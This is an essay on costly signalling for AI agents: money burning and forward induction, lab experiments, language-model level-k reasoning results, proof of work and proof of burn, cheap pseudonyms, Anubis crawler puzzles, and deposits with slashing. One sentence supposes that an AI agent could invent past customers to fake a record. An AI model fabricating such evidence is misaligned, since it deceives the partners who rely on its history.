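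Chicken meets both conditions. Suppose A can burn 1 before the game. If A burns and then yields, it gets 2 if B yields and 0 if B stands firm. If A expects B to yield more than one time in three, it does better to stand firm after burning. If it expects B to yield less often, burning and then yielding gives it less than 2/3 on average, while yielding without burning gives it at least 1. So A has no reason to burn and then yield. B should therefore expect A to stand firm after burning, and should yield, which guarantees A 4 if it burns. Yielding without burning gives A at most 3, so B should expect A to stand firm even if it burns nothing. B then yields, and A gets 5 without burning anything.

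The option to burn changes only what B expects A to do, not A's incentives. Once B yields, A wants to stand firm with or without the option.

The prisoner's dilemma fails the second condition. A's favorite outcome is to defect while B cooperates, but B's best response to defection is to defect. A also cannot use a burn to signal that it will cooperate, since it would still rather defect. The option to burn can help an agent choose among existing equilibria but cannot create a new one.

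### Why one size of burn may not be enough

Proposition 1 lets A choose among many amounts to burn, though a single amount was enough in the battle of the sexes. Ben-Porath and Dekel show why one amount is not always enough, using a game in which both agents get 90 if they choose X, 72 if they choose Y and nothing if they differ. A can secure an average of 40 whatever B does, by choosing X with probability 4/9. Burning therefore rules out a later choice of Y only if A burns at least 32, which reduces the most A can get from Y to 40. But burning 32 and choosing X gives A at most 58, less than the 72 that A might get from Y without burning. The deletions therefore stop there, and B learns nothing from A's decision not to burn.

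If A can burn any multiple of 10, it can reach its favorite outcome in stages. Each row of the table uses the guarantee from the row above.

| Amount burnt | Most A can then get from Y | What A can already guarantee | What A can guarantee by burning this amount and choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 40 | 50 |
| 30 | 42 | 50 | 60 |
| 20 | 52 | 60 | 70 |
| 10 | 62 | 70 | 80 |
| 0 | 72 | 80 | 90 |

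In every row, Y gives A less than A can already guarantee, so B can expect A to choose X. Although the two agents want the same outcome here, B has to follow nine deletions to conclude that an agent that burns nothing will choose X.

The same reasoning can give a worker who signals their type a bargaining advantage as well. Ben-Porath and Dekel changed Spence's labor market so that the worker and the employer each name a wage at the same time, in steps of 0.1, and the employer hires the worker only if its offer at least matches the worker's demand. In the only outcome that survives a forward-induction test, less productive workers get no education and a wage of 0.9, while more productive workers get one unit of education and a wage of 1.9. Both kinds of worker can take almost everything they produce because they have the option to get a little more education, and the employer has no similar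 option.

### When both sides can burn

Most agents that can watch a partner burn money have money of their own. If B can still burn after A has had its chance, B is in A's earlier position, and the same five steps give B its favorite outcome. Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that the last player able to burn is the strongest. In chicken, if A burns 1 and B can then burn 1 too, A should expect B to stand firm, so A yields and ends up with 0. With Schelling's binding commitments, the advantage goes to whoever commits first, because a driver who can no longer swerve cannot react to the other driver, while an agent that has burnt money still can.

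B can undo the effect of a rejected outside offer in the same way. Suppose A turns down a sure 2 to play the battle of the sexes, and B can then burn 2. B would never burn 2 and then choose X, because that pays it at most −1. A would therefore respond to a burn with Y, which guarantees B a payoff of 3. Choosing X without burning pays B at most 1, so A should expect Y even if B burns nothing. Playing the game is now worth only 1 to A, so A takes the 2. Ben-Porath and Dekel call B's move a counter-signal. It has no equivalent when a burn reveals A's type, because B cannot change that type by burning money.

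Simultaneous burning can cause trouble even between agents with the same favorite outcome. Ben-Porath and Dekel give this example.

| | B cooperates | B plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| A plays safe | 7, 0 | 6, 6 |

If only A can burn 1.5, having the option leads both agents to cooperate. Burning and then playing safe pays A at most 5.5, less than the 6 it can guarantee without burning, so if A burns, B can expect it to cooperate and will cooperate too. Burning therefore guarantees A 7.5, more than it could get by playing safe. So even if A doesn't burn, B can expect it to cooperate, and both get 9.

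If both agents can burn 1.5 at the same time and see what the other did before they play, iterated deletion removes only the plan of burning and then playing safe regardless. Both agents may still burn and then play safe, which leaves each with 4.5. This can happen if each expects cooperation only when it alone burns. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because either agent could have had at least 6 by keeping its money and playing safe. Iterated deletion cannot rule it out, however, because the method removes only strategies that no belief about the other player could justify.

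Ben-Porath and Dekel found an arrangement that avoids this problem for any number of players who share a favorite outcome. The players signal one after another, then all act simultaneously. Each player sees only the signals sent before its own, so it can't adjust its plans to a later one.

On an open network, any agent with money could burn some at any time, and each would want to burn last. If there were a deadline, both might wait until the final moment and in effect burn simultaneously. A marketplace could prevent this by letting only one side burn money, or by enforcing Ben-Porath and Dekel's sequence. But a marketplace with that much control could instead recommend an equilibrium, which each agent would have reason to follow if it expected the other to do so. Without such a marketplace, the option to burn money favors an agent that can still spend when its partner cannot, for example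 because the partner has used up its budget.

### What people do with the option

Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, had people play the battle of the sexes and gave one player the option to burn money. The option helped that player when participants saw the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they saw it as a payoff table. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, count the advantage in the sequential version as support for Ben-Porath and Dekel. But Huck and Müller also ran a control in which the first player only chose between two identical games, and this choice helped the first player in a similar way even though it involved no sacrifice. Participants may have favored whoever moved first. Participants burnt money in only about 6% of cases.

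A later experiment with 96 students in Wrocław, Poland, better separated forward induction from the advantage of moving first. Two players each chose a large or a small set of shapes and earned money for the shapes they received. They did best by choosing different sets, and each preferred the large one. Before choosing, the first player could burn one point. These were the first player's payoffs in one version.

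| First player's choice | Without burning | After burning 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large set, while the other takes the small one | 6 | 5 |
| Small set, while the other takes the large one | 4 | 3 |
| Same set as the other | 3 | 2 |

A first player who burns a point and then takes the small set gets at most 3, which they could have guaranteed without burning. The second player should therefore expect a burner to take the large set. If burning can secure 5 in this way, a first player who keeps the point must also want the large set, because the small one yields at most 4.

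The students practiced the game for 16 rounds and then played another 16 with the option to burn a point. In the control group, the first player pressed one of two keys without knowing which one would burn the point, so a burn could not reveal that player's plan.

First players who could burn money deliberately did so in 37.5% of rounds. They got their favorite outcome in 38% of rounds when they burnt money and 12% when they did not. Burning affected both players' choices much less in the control group. An eye tracker followed one participant in each session. When the first player's choice was deliberate, second players looked at the rejected game in 62.5% of rounds, compared with 14% when the choice was random. When they looked at it after a deliberate choice, the first player got their favorite outcome in 69% of rounds after a burn and 4% after no burn, though there were few such rounds.

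The students responded much less to the second step. First players who chose not to burn got their least favorite outcome half the time. This was better than the 61% for first players in the control group whose point was not burned by chance, but worse than the 41% in practice rounds where nobody could burn. The difference from practice could reflect the order of the rounds. It could also mean that second players took an unused option as a sign of weakness, which is the opposite of Ben-Porath and Dekel's conclusion.

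The first step is easier because the second player only has to see that nobody would give up a point just to settle for less. The second step requires the second player to imagine a burn that never happened, work out how it would have responded, assume that the first player predicted this response, and then interpret the decision not to burn accordingly. A simpler explanation for not burning is that the first player wanted to keep the point. Even a first player who understands the argument may doubt that the second player does. Researchers found this kind of doubt when they asked people about their reasoning in a game with an outside offer.

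Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2013), in *Shaping beliefs in experimental markets for expert services*, studied a market in which an expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as a mechanic often does. Having the option to burn money did not raise the expert's payoff, whether or not the expert used it. Beck and colleagues were not surprised that an unused option had no effect, since the argument that it should requires players to hold many layers of belief about each other's rationality, but they were puzzled that actually burning money had no effect either.

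An unused option can be effective when the players' interests coincide. Blume and colleagues had 250 people play 40 rounds of a game much like the 9, 9 game, with changing partners. If both players chose the risky action, each earned 200 more than if both played safe. In most conditions, both players could first send a message naming an action, and the cost of a message varied by condition.

| Cost of a message | How often players sent the message for the risky action | How often they chose the risky action |
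|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | – | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

When a message cost 10 or 100, most players sent none and still chose the risky action. They did so from the first round, before they could have learned it by playing. When a message cost more than it could gain them, players rarely sent one and mostly chose the safe action.

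Iterated deletion makes no prediction here, because both players can pay. Blume and colleagues explain the result with a version of forward induction that starts from an equilibrium the players expect. Suppose everyone expects silence followed by the safe action. A player who pays 10 for a message must hope to earn more than the safe payoff, and only the risky action can provide that. The partner should therefore take the risky action too, which gives both players a reason to abandon the expected equilibrium. The same argument does not rule out silence followed by the risky action, because nobody can hope to do better by paying.

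This is encouraging for agents that want the same outcome and can all burn money, but it doesn't help agents with opposed interests. Blume and colleagues see no basis for forward induction in the battle of the sexes when both players can burn money.

### Whether language models reason this way

No published experiment appears to directly test forward induction in language models, with burnt money or with a rejected outside offer. The closest evidence comes from studies of how many steps a model can follow in reasoning about what the other player expects. These studies use level-*k* reasoning, in which a level-0 player does not think about its opponent, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

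Earlier work such as *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) used well-known games from behavioral economics. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, worried that models might have memorized the answers to such games, so they altered three familiar games and built a new one. In one of these four games, each player requests an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 if the request is exactly 2 less than the opponent's, or 8 if it is exactly 1 less. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68 and a level-2 player 66. Because each level has a different move, a model's choice reveals its depth of reasoning.

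They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on up to ten levels. When the models received a description of the opponent's level, the first three chose exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in 41% to 54%. In the trials it got wrong, its individual best responses were correct, but it took the wrong number of steps, usually one too few.

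The models did much worse in most of the games when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, accuracy was 55% to 66% in the new game, 10% to 18% in an auction and below 3% in a bargaining game. It stayed above 80% only in the number game. Some errors came from thinking too far ahead. When the opponent was not reasoning strategically, the models needed only a single best response but often went several steps further. All four models were more accurate when they wrote out what the opponent expected them to do, but Sonnet did this in only 6% of trials and DeepSeek in 66%.

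These results suggest that models like these could follow the five deletions in the battle of the sexes if someone laid them out. But an agent that watches a partner burn money, or decline to, has to infer the partner's reasoning from its behavior, which the models struggled to do. Forward induction also depends on a single revealing choice rather than a record of past moves, so a model could do better or worse at it.

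A model might also recognize a type of game without working through the specific game it is playing. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had models from the older Qwen 2.5 family play a game in which each player can contribute to a shared pot but earns more by contributing nothing. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But it almost always kept contributing in a round that the instructions identified as the last, when it had nothing left to gain from cooperation. Teo notes that more capable models do defect in the last round.

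A direct test could use a game of chicken in which only player A can burn money. A model playing B should yield after a burn of 1, but a burn of 0.5 should not change its play, because A could burn 0.5 and still have reason to yield. The test could also check whether the model yields when A can burn 1 but doesn't, and whether its behavior changes when A's choice is random, as in Wrocław. Researchers would need to vary the payoffs and the story, since Ben-Porath and Dekel's solution may be in a model's training data. Without such evidence, an agent cannot safely assume that its partner will treat an unused option to burn as a sign of strength.

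## Proof of work and proof of burn: showing a stranger that resources are gone

The other player could see every burn described so far, but two agents on a network cannot see each other's burns. If A announces that it has just destroyed 6, the announcement is cheap talk unless B can check it. Checking must also take far fewer resources than burning, because B may hear from thousands of strangers a day. A can meet both requirements by solving a puzzle whose answer is hard to find and easy to check, or by destroying digital money on a public ledger.

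### How proof of work operates

Proof of work relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits (zeros and ones). The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. The best known way to find a text whose hash starts with many zeros is to try one text after another.

Suppose B replies only to agents that have solved a 20-bit puzzle. B sends A a challenge, a random string that it has never used before. A adds a number to the end of the challenge and hashes the result, changing the number until the first 20 bits of the hash are all zero. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, so A needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tries on average. A then sends the number to B, which computes one hash to check it. A puzzle with *k* leading zero bits takes 2ᵏ tries on average, so each additional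 bit doubles the work A can expect to do, while B still computes one hash.

B can confirm the answer but cannot see how many tries A made. About one solver in seven needs more than twice the average, and about one in ten needs a tenth of the average or less. B can reduce the role of luck by setting 16 puzzles of 16 bits each instead of one 20-bit puzzle. The average total number of tries is the same, but it varies a quarter as much, and B has to compute 16 hashes instead of one to check the answers. In *Hashcash*, Back (2002) credits the cryptographers Ari Juels and John Brainard with the idea of splitting a puzzle.

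### One partner, one occasion

In the five-round game, a burn of 6 deters an exploiter because it gains only 4 from one partner's trust. If the exploiter could show the same solution to ten partners, it would gain 40 for the same burn of 6. Each solution must therefore be tied to one recipient and one occasion, which B ensures by issuing a fresh challenge.

An email sender can't ask the recipient for a challenge first. In Hashcash, which Back proposed in 1997 to limit junk mail, the sender's text must include the recipient's address and can include the time. The recipient rejects solutions made out to anyone else and keeps a list of those it has received, so that nobody can use one twice. It can delete solutions from the list once they expire.

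A determined attacker can still compute solutions in advance. Back imagined one that spends a year preparing solutions that are all valid on the same day, then overwhelms a server with them. He suggested that the text also include a public value that nobody can predict, such as the week's winning lottery numbers.

For third parties to rely on the proof too, B must have no shortcut for producing solutions. Back gives the example of an advertiser who pays a website's owner for each visit. If every visitor has to solve a puzzle and the owner knows a shortcut, the owner can invent any number of visitors. An AI agent could invent past customers in the same way. Hashcash has no shortcut, so anyone can check a published solution.

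### From junk mail to Bitcoin

The idea is older than Hashcash. Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed it in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, after one of them came home from a short vacation to 241 messages. The sender would compute a moderately hard function of the message, the time and the destination, and the recipient's software would discard any message without a correct result. Dwork and Naor also required that a thousand messages take about a thousand times as much computation as one. Each user would keep a list of correspondents, such as friends, whose messages needed no proof.

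*The Bitcoin Annotated* recounts that email providers eventually dealt with spam through filters and reputation systems instead. Hashcash found its main use in Bitcoin, whose unidentified inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, cited it in the 2008 paper that introduced the currency. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger by searching for a hash that meets a target, and the winner collects a reward. Users accept the version of the ledger with the most work behind it, so they don't need to know who the miners are.

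### Destroying digital money

People can also burn money in public on ledgers like Bitcoin's. Spending coins held at an address requires a matching secret key, so if nobody can have that key, any coins sent to the address are gone for good. People had been burning coins this way for some time before *Proof of Burn* (Karantias, Kiayias and Zindros, 2020) gave the first formal definition. Its protocol has one function that generates a burn address and another that checks that nobody can spend from it.

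Proof of burn requires three properties. Unspendability means that nobody can recover coins sent to an address that passes the check. Binding means that the burner can attach a text tag to a particular burn. An agent could use a tag such as "A's burn for B, deal 17", which would stop it from reusing the burn with C. Uncensorability means that a burn address looks like any other, so miners who disapprove of burning cannot identify these payments and refuse to process them.

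A small change to the way Bitcoin addresses are made provides all three. An ordinary address comes from the hash of a public key, the openly shared counterpart of the secret key. The protocol instead hashes the tag and flips the last bit of the result. Without the flip, a cheat could use its own public key as the tag and get an address it could spend from. A can make the payment from a standard wallet. Once A reveals the tag, B can repeat the calculation and look for the payment on the ledger. Karantias and colleagues also wrote a program for Ethereum, another blockchain, that verifies Bitcoin burns for about the price of an ordinary Bitcoin transaction, so A and B do not need to use the same ledger.

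Proof of burn removes one of the weaknesses of computational puzzles, which is that a hash costs less to compute for whoever has better hardware. A coin has the same market price for everyone, so even a thief who burns stolen coins gives up what they would have sold for.

### What the stranger still does not know

Either proof shows that somebody gave something up, but not who. A may have bought its solution from a data center, or the coins may have come from a sponsor who wants B to trust A. If A paid the supplier, A still gave something up. If the sponsor paid, B has learned about the sponsor's interests but very little about A's.

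The proof also doesn't show what the resource was worth to the spender. If a currency's total value stays the same, burning some coins makes the rest more valuable. Suppose A's principal owns 30% of such a currency. If A burns coins worth 6, the principal's other coins gain about 1.8, so the real loss is only about 4.2. A company that issues its own token and still holds most of it can make large burns at little cost.

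Burning resources leaves A's incentives unchanged, so neither proof of work nor proof of burn shows what A will do next. B still has to judge whether the separating condition holds, because a hash cannot verify it.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a puzzle to help websites tell AI agents from simple scripts. The website fills a story template with random names and values, then asks a question about the result. Eight language models answered 96.5% of these questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At $10 per million tokens, that is about 1.6 cents per challenge. This cost is less certain than the cost of a hash, because anyone who learned the templates could write a script that answers without a model. Xu and Li therefore recommend keeping the templates secret and replacing them periodically. They also recommend that each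 result expire and apply only to a particular client and operation, much as a Hashcash solution does.

### The price of a new identity

A reputation can discourage cheating only if the cheater cannot easily discard it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a large population of players who meet at random, live for a limited time and can change their names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players.

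In the prisoner's dilemma, this could mean that a newcomer cooperates in its first round while its established partner defects, so the newcomer gets 0 instead of 3. An established agent that cheats a trusting partner gains 2, but must then take a new name and lose 3 as a newcomer again. If there is a 4/5 chance of another round, its expected loss is 4/5 × 3 = 2.4, slightly more than it gained by cheating.

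Friedman and Resnick proved that if players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium in their model can sustain much more cooperation than one in which players distrust newcomers. If nobody made mistakes, a community could trust every newcomer and threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single betrayal, but a mistake would soon trigger that threat and destroy the community. Honest newcomers therefore have to put up with distrust because anyone can easily take a new name. An entry fee allows everyone to trust newcomers immediately, but it keeps out those who expect to gain little from joining.

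Proof of work can serve as the fee. An agent generates a public key to use as its name, then searches for a number that, combined with the key, gives a hash with enough leading zeros. Here the agent can safely show one solution to every partner, because the partners share one record of its behavior. An honest agent does the work once and keeps its name when it changes partners, while a cheat has to repeat the work for a new name each time it is exposed.

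An operator can run a thousand copies of an agent under one name. If they all cheat before anyone updates the record, the operator gains 2 from each copy but loses only one identity. The fee must therefore grow with the number of deals that an identity can have open at once. Dues also fail to impose a loss when one operator controls both the newcomer and its established partner, because the operator pays itself. A burn or a computational puzzle avoids this problem because nobody receives what the newcomer gives up.

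Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed limiting identities without charging for them. They blamed bad behavior online on disposable identities rather than anonymity, and suggested in-person gatherings where each attendee receives exactly one online persona. Someone who runs a thousand agents would then have one record for all of them.

### When attackers have cheaper computers

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard an email puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They estimated that a typical computer sent 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. A spammer who earned a tenth of a cent per message and wanted $2 a day from each machine, half of it to cover costs, would need to send 2,000 messages a day from each. To prevent this, each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds. The 2,000 limit is 33 times what the typical computer sent,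 but a spammer can buy fast machines while honest users use the computers they already have. Even with puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed does, the fastest machines were four times as fast as the slowest, which reduces the margin from 33 times to about 8.

Spammers can also take over other people's computers. If they controlled a million machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would require puzzles that take 346 seconds, which would limit each machine to about 250 messages a day. That is only four times what the average honest user sends, and some send far more than the average. Laurie and Clayton examined the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Many customers sent their mail in short bursts, so the easier puzzle would have delayed 5% of them in some hour of the day, and the harder one 13%.

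Back objected that the calculation assumed a system would require work for every message, when it could require work only for introductions. Laurie (2004), in an email on *Proof-of-work analysis*, conceded that this might change the result but thought it would add a lot of complications. Burning resources once to start a relationship is much closer to Back's version, so the email figures do not rule it out. The hardware gap is a more serious problem. A fourfold difference in speed cuts an exploiter's cost to 0.25 of an honest agent's, below the 0.4 that the five-round game requires, and for someone using hijacked computers the ratio is close to zero.

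### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Website operators have been testing proof of work on a large scale since 2025. Crawlers that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models, were overloading their servers, so many operators installed Anubis, a free program that makes each visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it can load a page. By default, the puzzle has a difficulty of 16 bits, and solving it gives the browser access for a week.

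Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, estimated what this costs a crawler. A small cloud machine that Google offers for free could compute about 2²¹ hashes a second. Ormandy assumed one protected site for each of the 11,508 GitHub users who had starred the project. The machine could solve all the sites' puzzles in about six minutes, so a week's access to every site would cost almost nothing. He also found that he could exchange the same solution for a new pass the next day, which is reuse that Hashcash's list prevents. Anubis's maintainer fixed the flaw within minutes of his report.

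Ormandy's estimate assumes that a crawler keeps its pass for the week. According to a comment in the online discussion *Anubis works*, the worst crawlers keep changing their internet addresses to look like many different visitors. A crawler that keeps one address or openly identifies itself mostly avoids the puzzle, but the website can then limit how many pages it loads. On this view, Anubis makes crawlers do computation for each new identity. That computation costs very little, however. A crawler that solved a new puzzle for every page could still load 32 pages a second on Ormandy's machine, or a million in under nine hours. If the machine cost a cent an hour, the million pages would cost about 9 cents.

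Each puzzle takes visitors far longer, because code in a web browser computes hashes slowly. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) assumes 50 million hashes a second for a purpose-built program and half a million for a browser. The last row applies the same speeds to a harder puzzle.

| Leading zero bits | Average tries | Purpose-built program | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.0013 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
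| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 0.34 seconds | 34 seconds |

Making the puzzle harder does not help, because the crawler's cost is about a hundredth of the visitor's at every level. One operator, monsieuricon, found that the 24-bit setting made a site usable only for extremely patient people. A commenter on flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis* explained that proof of work is better suited to problems such as password guessing, where the attacker has to make millions of attempts for each one that an honest user makes, and so does nearly all the computation that a slow hash requires. A crawler needs so few solutions that its bill stays small.

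*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 automated tools on websites set up with various defenses. Anubis blocked all three simple download programs but let through all three tools that control a real browser and all six AI web agents. The download programs failed because they could not run JavaScript, the browser language that the puzzle requires, and not because the puzzle took too much computation. The names they sent probably also identified them as bots.

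Experience on real websites fits this explanation. Anubis protected the code-hosting site Codeberg until crawlers learned to solve its puzzles in August 2025, according to Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*. In November, Brucker (2025) reported in *More attacks by dump AI-bots* that Anubis still greatly reduced the load on his servers, but he expected crawlers to adapt once enough sites used it. Anubis's creator, Xe Iaso, has since added an optional puzzle that needs a lot of memory as well as processing (*It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*). This should narrow the hardware gap, though by Laurie and Clayton's figures even a gap of four is too wide for the five-round game.

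### Security that has to be bought again every day

Bitcoin avoids the problem of slow honest users by paying its miners, who buy the best hardware they can. In *Trust at Scale*, the economist Eric Budish (2025) shows that this creates a different problem, which he derives from two conditions. Suppose miners run *N* units of computing power, each costing *c* to run for the time it takes to add a block, and the winner of each block receives *P*. One unit then earns *P*/*N* per block on average. The first condition is that miners keep joining until this equals *c*, so together they spend *Nc* = *P* on every block.

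The second condition is that an attack must not pay. Someone with slightly more computing power than all the other miners combined can rewrite recent blocks, for example to take back a payment after receiving the goods. Renting that much power for *T* blocks costs about *TNc*, which equals *TP*. If a successful attack is worth *V*, the system is safe only if

*P* > *V*/*T*.

Suppose an attack takes 12 blocks, about two hours on Bitcoin, and would gain $1.2 million. To deter it, miners' reward must exceed $100,000 per block. Bitcoin adds about 144 blocks a day, so users have to pay miners more than $14.4 million a day to prevent a theft of $1.2 million. If the possible gain grows tenfold, the daily payment must too. By contrast, a credible threat of punishment by courts and police can protect a great deal of property without costing more each time the property gains value.

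Burning resources to win a partner's trust has the same drawback. If every payoff in the five-round game were a thousand times larger, each honest agent would have to burn between 4,000 and 10,000 for every new partner.

Bitcoin has survived at a lower price than the formula suggests. Budish (2019) offered an explanation in a talk on *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*. Mining hardware is too specialized for any other use, so if an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's machines would become worthless. The attacker therefore risks the full price of the hardware, not just two hours' rent. But this protection depends on a collapse that would also ruin everyone else.

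Requiring participants to lock up coins instead of computing does not by itself reduce the cost. Gans and Gandal (2019) found in *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain* that the cost is the same but takes the form of money that its owners cannot use. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) proved in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* that if participants can come and go unannounced, no system can make an attack expensive for an attacker with a majority without also ruining honest participants. If those with locked coins must stay online, slashing can confine the loss to the attacker, as long as messages arrive on time and the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the locked coins.

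## Deposits that are lost when a promise is broken

Burnt money is gone whether or not the agent keeps its word, so even honest agents have to pay to be trusted. An agent can avoid most of this expense by staking something it loses only if it cheats. It can also make cheating impossible.

### Removing the option to cheat

An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy gains nothing by trying to scare it off. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people could make a similar commitment. Before receiving offers, players could commit to rejecting them, which can force the other side to concede more. Players used this option, but less than theory predicts.

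Promises need a more selective way of removing options, because an agent that can only cooperate gives its partner a reason to defect. Two agents swapping datasets could each upload a file to an escrow service that releases the files only when both have arrived, so neither can take the other's file without giving its own. But the service can easily check only that a file arrived, not that its data is real. Some promises also can't be secured by removing the option to break them. For example, an agent that promises to keep a file secret can always make a copy.

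An irreversible investment makes breaking a promise less attractive without ruling it out. Quek describes paying part of the cost in advance, and also spending that makes it cheaper to follow through later. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This did little to help the United States win a war, but it reduced what the country stood to lose by fighting one. An agent that promises to convert a client's archive could likewise build the conversion software first. If the software makes the job cheaper by more than the agent could gain by cheating, the agent will do the job. As with prepaid computing time, this works only if the investment is less useful elsewhere.

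Giving up an option entirely is dangerous for an agent whose instructions may turn out to be wrong. With a deposit, the agent keeps the option but must pay to use it. If it has deposited 3 and discovers that keeping its promise would cost its principal 50, it can break the promise and forfeit the 3. It keeps some of the flexibility that governments protect by writing loopholes into alliance treaties, and its partner knows what using that flexibility would cost.

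### Paying the other side to cooperate

An agent can also promise money for a particular outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study games where one player, the leader, commits to an action and to a list of payments that depend on the outcome. The other player sees the commitment and chooses the action with the highest payoff for itself. To get a particular response, the leader has to pay exactly what the other player could gain by switching to its best alternative.

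The table applies this rule to the prisoner's dilemma, with A as the leader.

| A commits to | Payment that makes B cooperate | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Defect | 1 − 0 = 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

When A can promise payments, it does best by openly defecting and paying B 1 (or slightly more) to cooperate anyway. B ends up no better off than under mutual defection, and the two agents together get 5 instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation.

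The result is fairer if both agents promise to pay 2.1 for the other's cooperation. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. An agent that defects on a cooperating partner still owes 2.1 and receives nothing, so it gets 2.9. Cooperating is also better against a defector, since it earns 2.1 instead of 1. But each agent would rather be the only leader, because it would then get 4, so a marketplace may have to require matching promises.

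Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient methods for computing the best commitment when there are only two players, including when the leader randomizes. They prove that the problem is NP-hard with three or more players and a single leader, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

A promise to pay is also only a promise, but A can make it credible by locking up the money in advance.

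### How large the deposit has to be

Suppose A and B each lock an amount *D* in a smart contract before playing the prisoner's dilemma, and the contract destroys the deposit of any agent that defects. If the contract always detects defection, an agent with a cooperating partner gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − *D* by defecting, so it cooperates if *D* is more than 2. With a defecting partner, it would gain only 1 by defecting, not counting the lost deposit, so the same deposit is enough. Each agent then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

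Both agents have to post a deposit, since otherwise B would defect while A was bound to cooperate. If only A can post one, the contract should seize it only if A defects after B has cooperated. B can then safely cooperate first.

Detection is rarely certain. Let *q* be the probability that an agent loses its deposit after defecting, and *f* the probability that it loses the deposit even though it cooperated. Cooperating is better if

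3 − *fD* > 5 − *qD*,

which means that

*D* > 2/(*q* − *f*).

If *q* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, the deposit must exceed 2/0.7, or about 2.86. The table gives the smallest deposit for other values and an honest agent's expected earnings after wrongful losses.

| Chance that a cheat loses the deposit (*q*) | Chance that an honest agent loses it (*f*) | Smallest deposit | Honest agent's average payoff |
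|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.86 | 2.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 1 |

Missing some of the cheating does little harm if honest agents never lose their deposits, because a larger deposit makes up for weak detection without leaving them worse off. Wrongful punishment is harder to fix, because a larger deposit also increases the honest agent's losses. In the last row, the honest agent averages 1, the same as it would get from mutual defection without a deposit. In this game, a deposit is worth posting only if a cheating agent is more than twice as likely to lose it as an honest one.

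### The cost of locking up money

While a deposit is locked, its owner cannot use the money. Let *r* be the cost of this as a share of the deposit. An honest agent then averages 3 − (*f* + *r*)*D*, and it should post the smallest sufficient deposit only if this is more than 1. That works out to

*r* < *q* − 2*f*.

With *q* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.1, the deposit is worth posting as long as locking it up costs less than 60% of its value. The actual cost is usually far lower. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) puts the annual return from staking ether, Ethereum's currency, at 2.63% before costs. Someone who locks up ether for a month instead of staking it gives up about 0.2% of its value, which is less than 0.01 on a deposit of 2.86. Running out of money is a bigger constraint, since an agent with 100 to pledge can have only about 35 such deals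 open at once.

Deposits work less well when profit margins are thin. Suppose a client pays an agent 100 in advance for a job that costs the agent 98. The agent earns 2 by doing the job and 100 by disappearing, so it gains 98 more by breaking its promise. With the same *q* and *f*, the deposit has to be at least 140. An honest agent should turn the job down, because it can expect to lose 14 through wrongful punishment in order to earn 2. Splitting the job into 50 stages, each with its own payment, reduces the deposit to 2.8. But if every stage carries the same risk of a wrong decision, the expected loss is still 50 × 0.28 = 14. The deal would be worthwhile only if decisions were more accurate or there were fewer of them.

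### Slashing on Ethereum

Ethereum relies on deposits to keep its ledger consistent. People who help run it operate validators, which are programs that propose and vote on blocks of transactions, and lock up at least 32 ether (ETH) for each validator. According to EconoTimes, active validators held 43.8 million ETH at the end of September 2026, or 35.9% of all ether.

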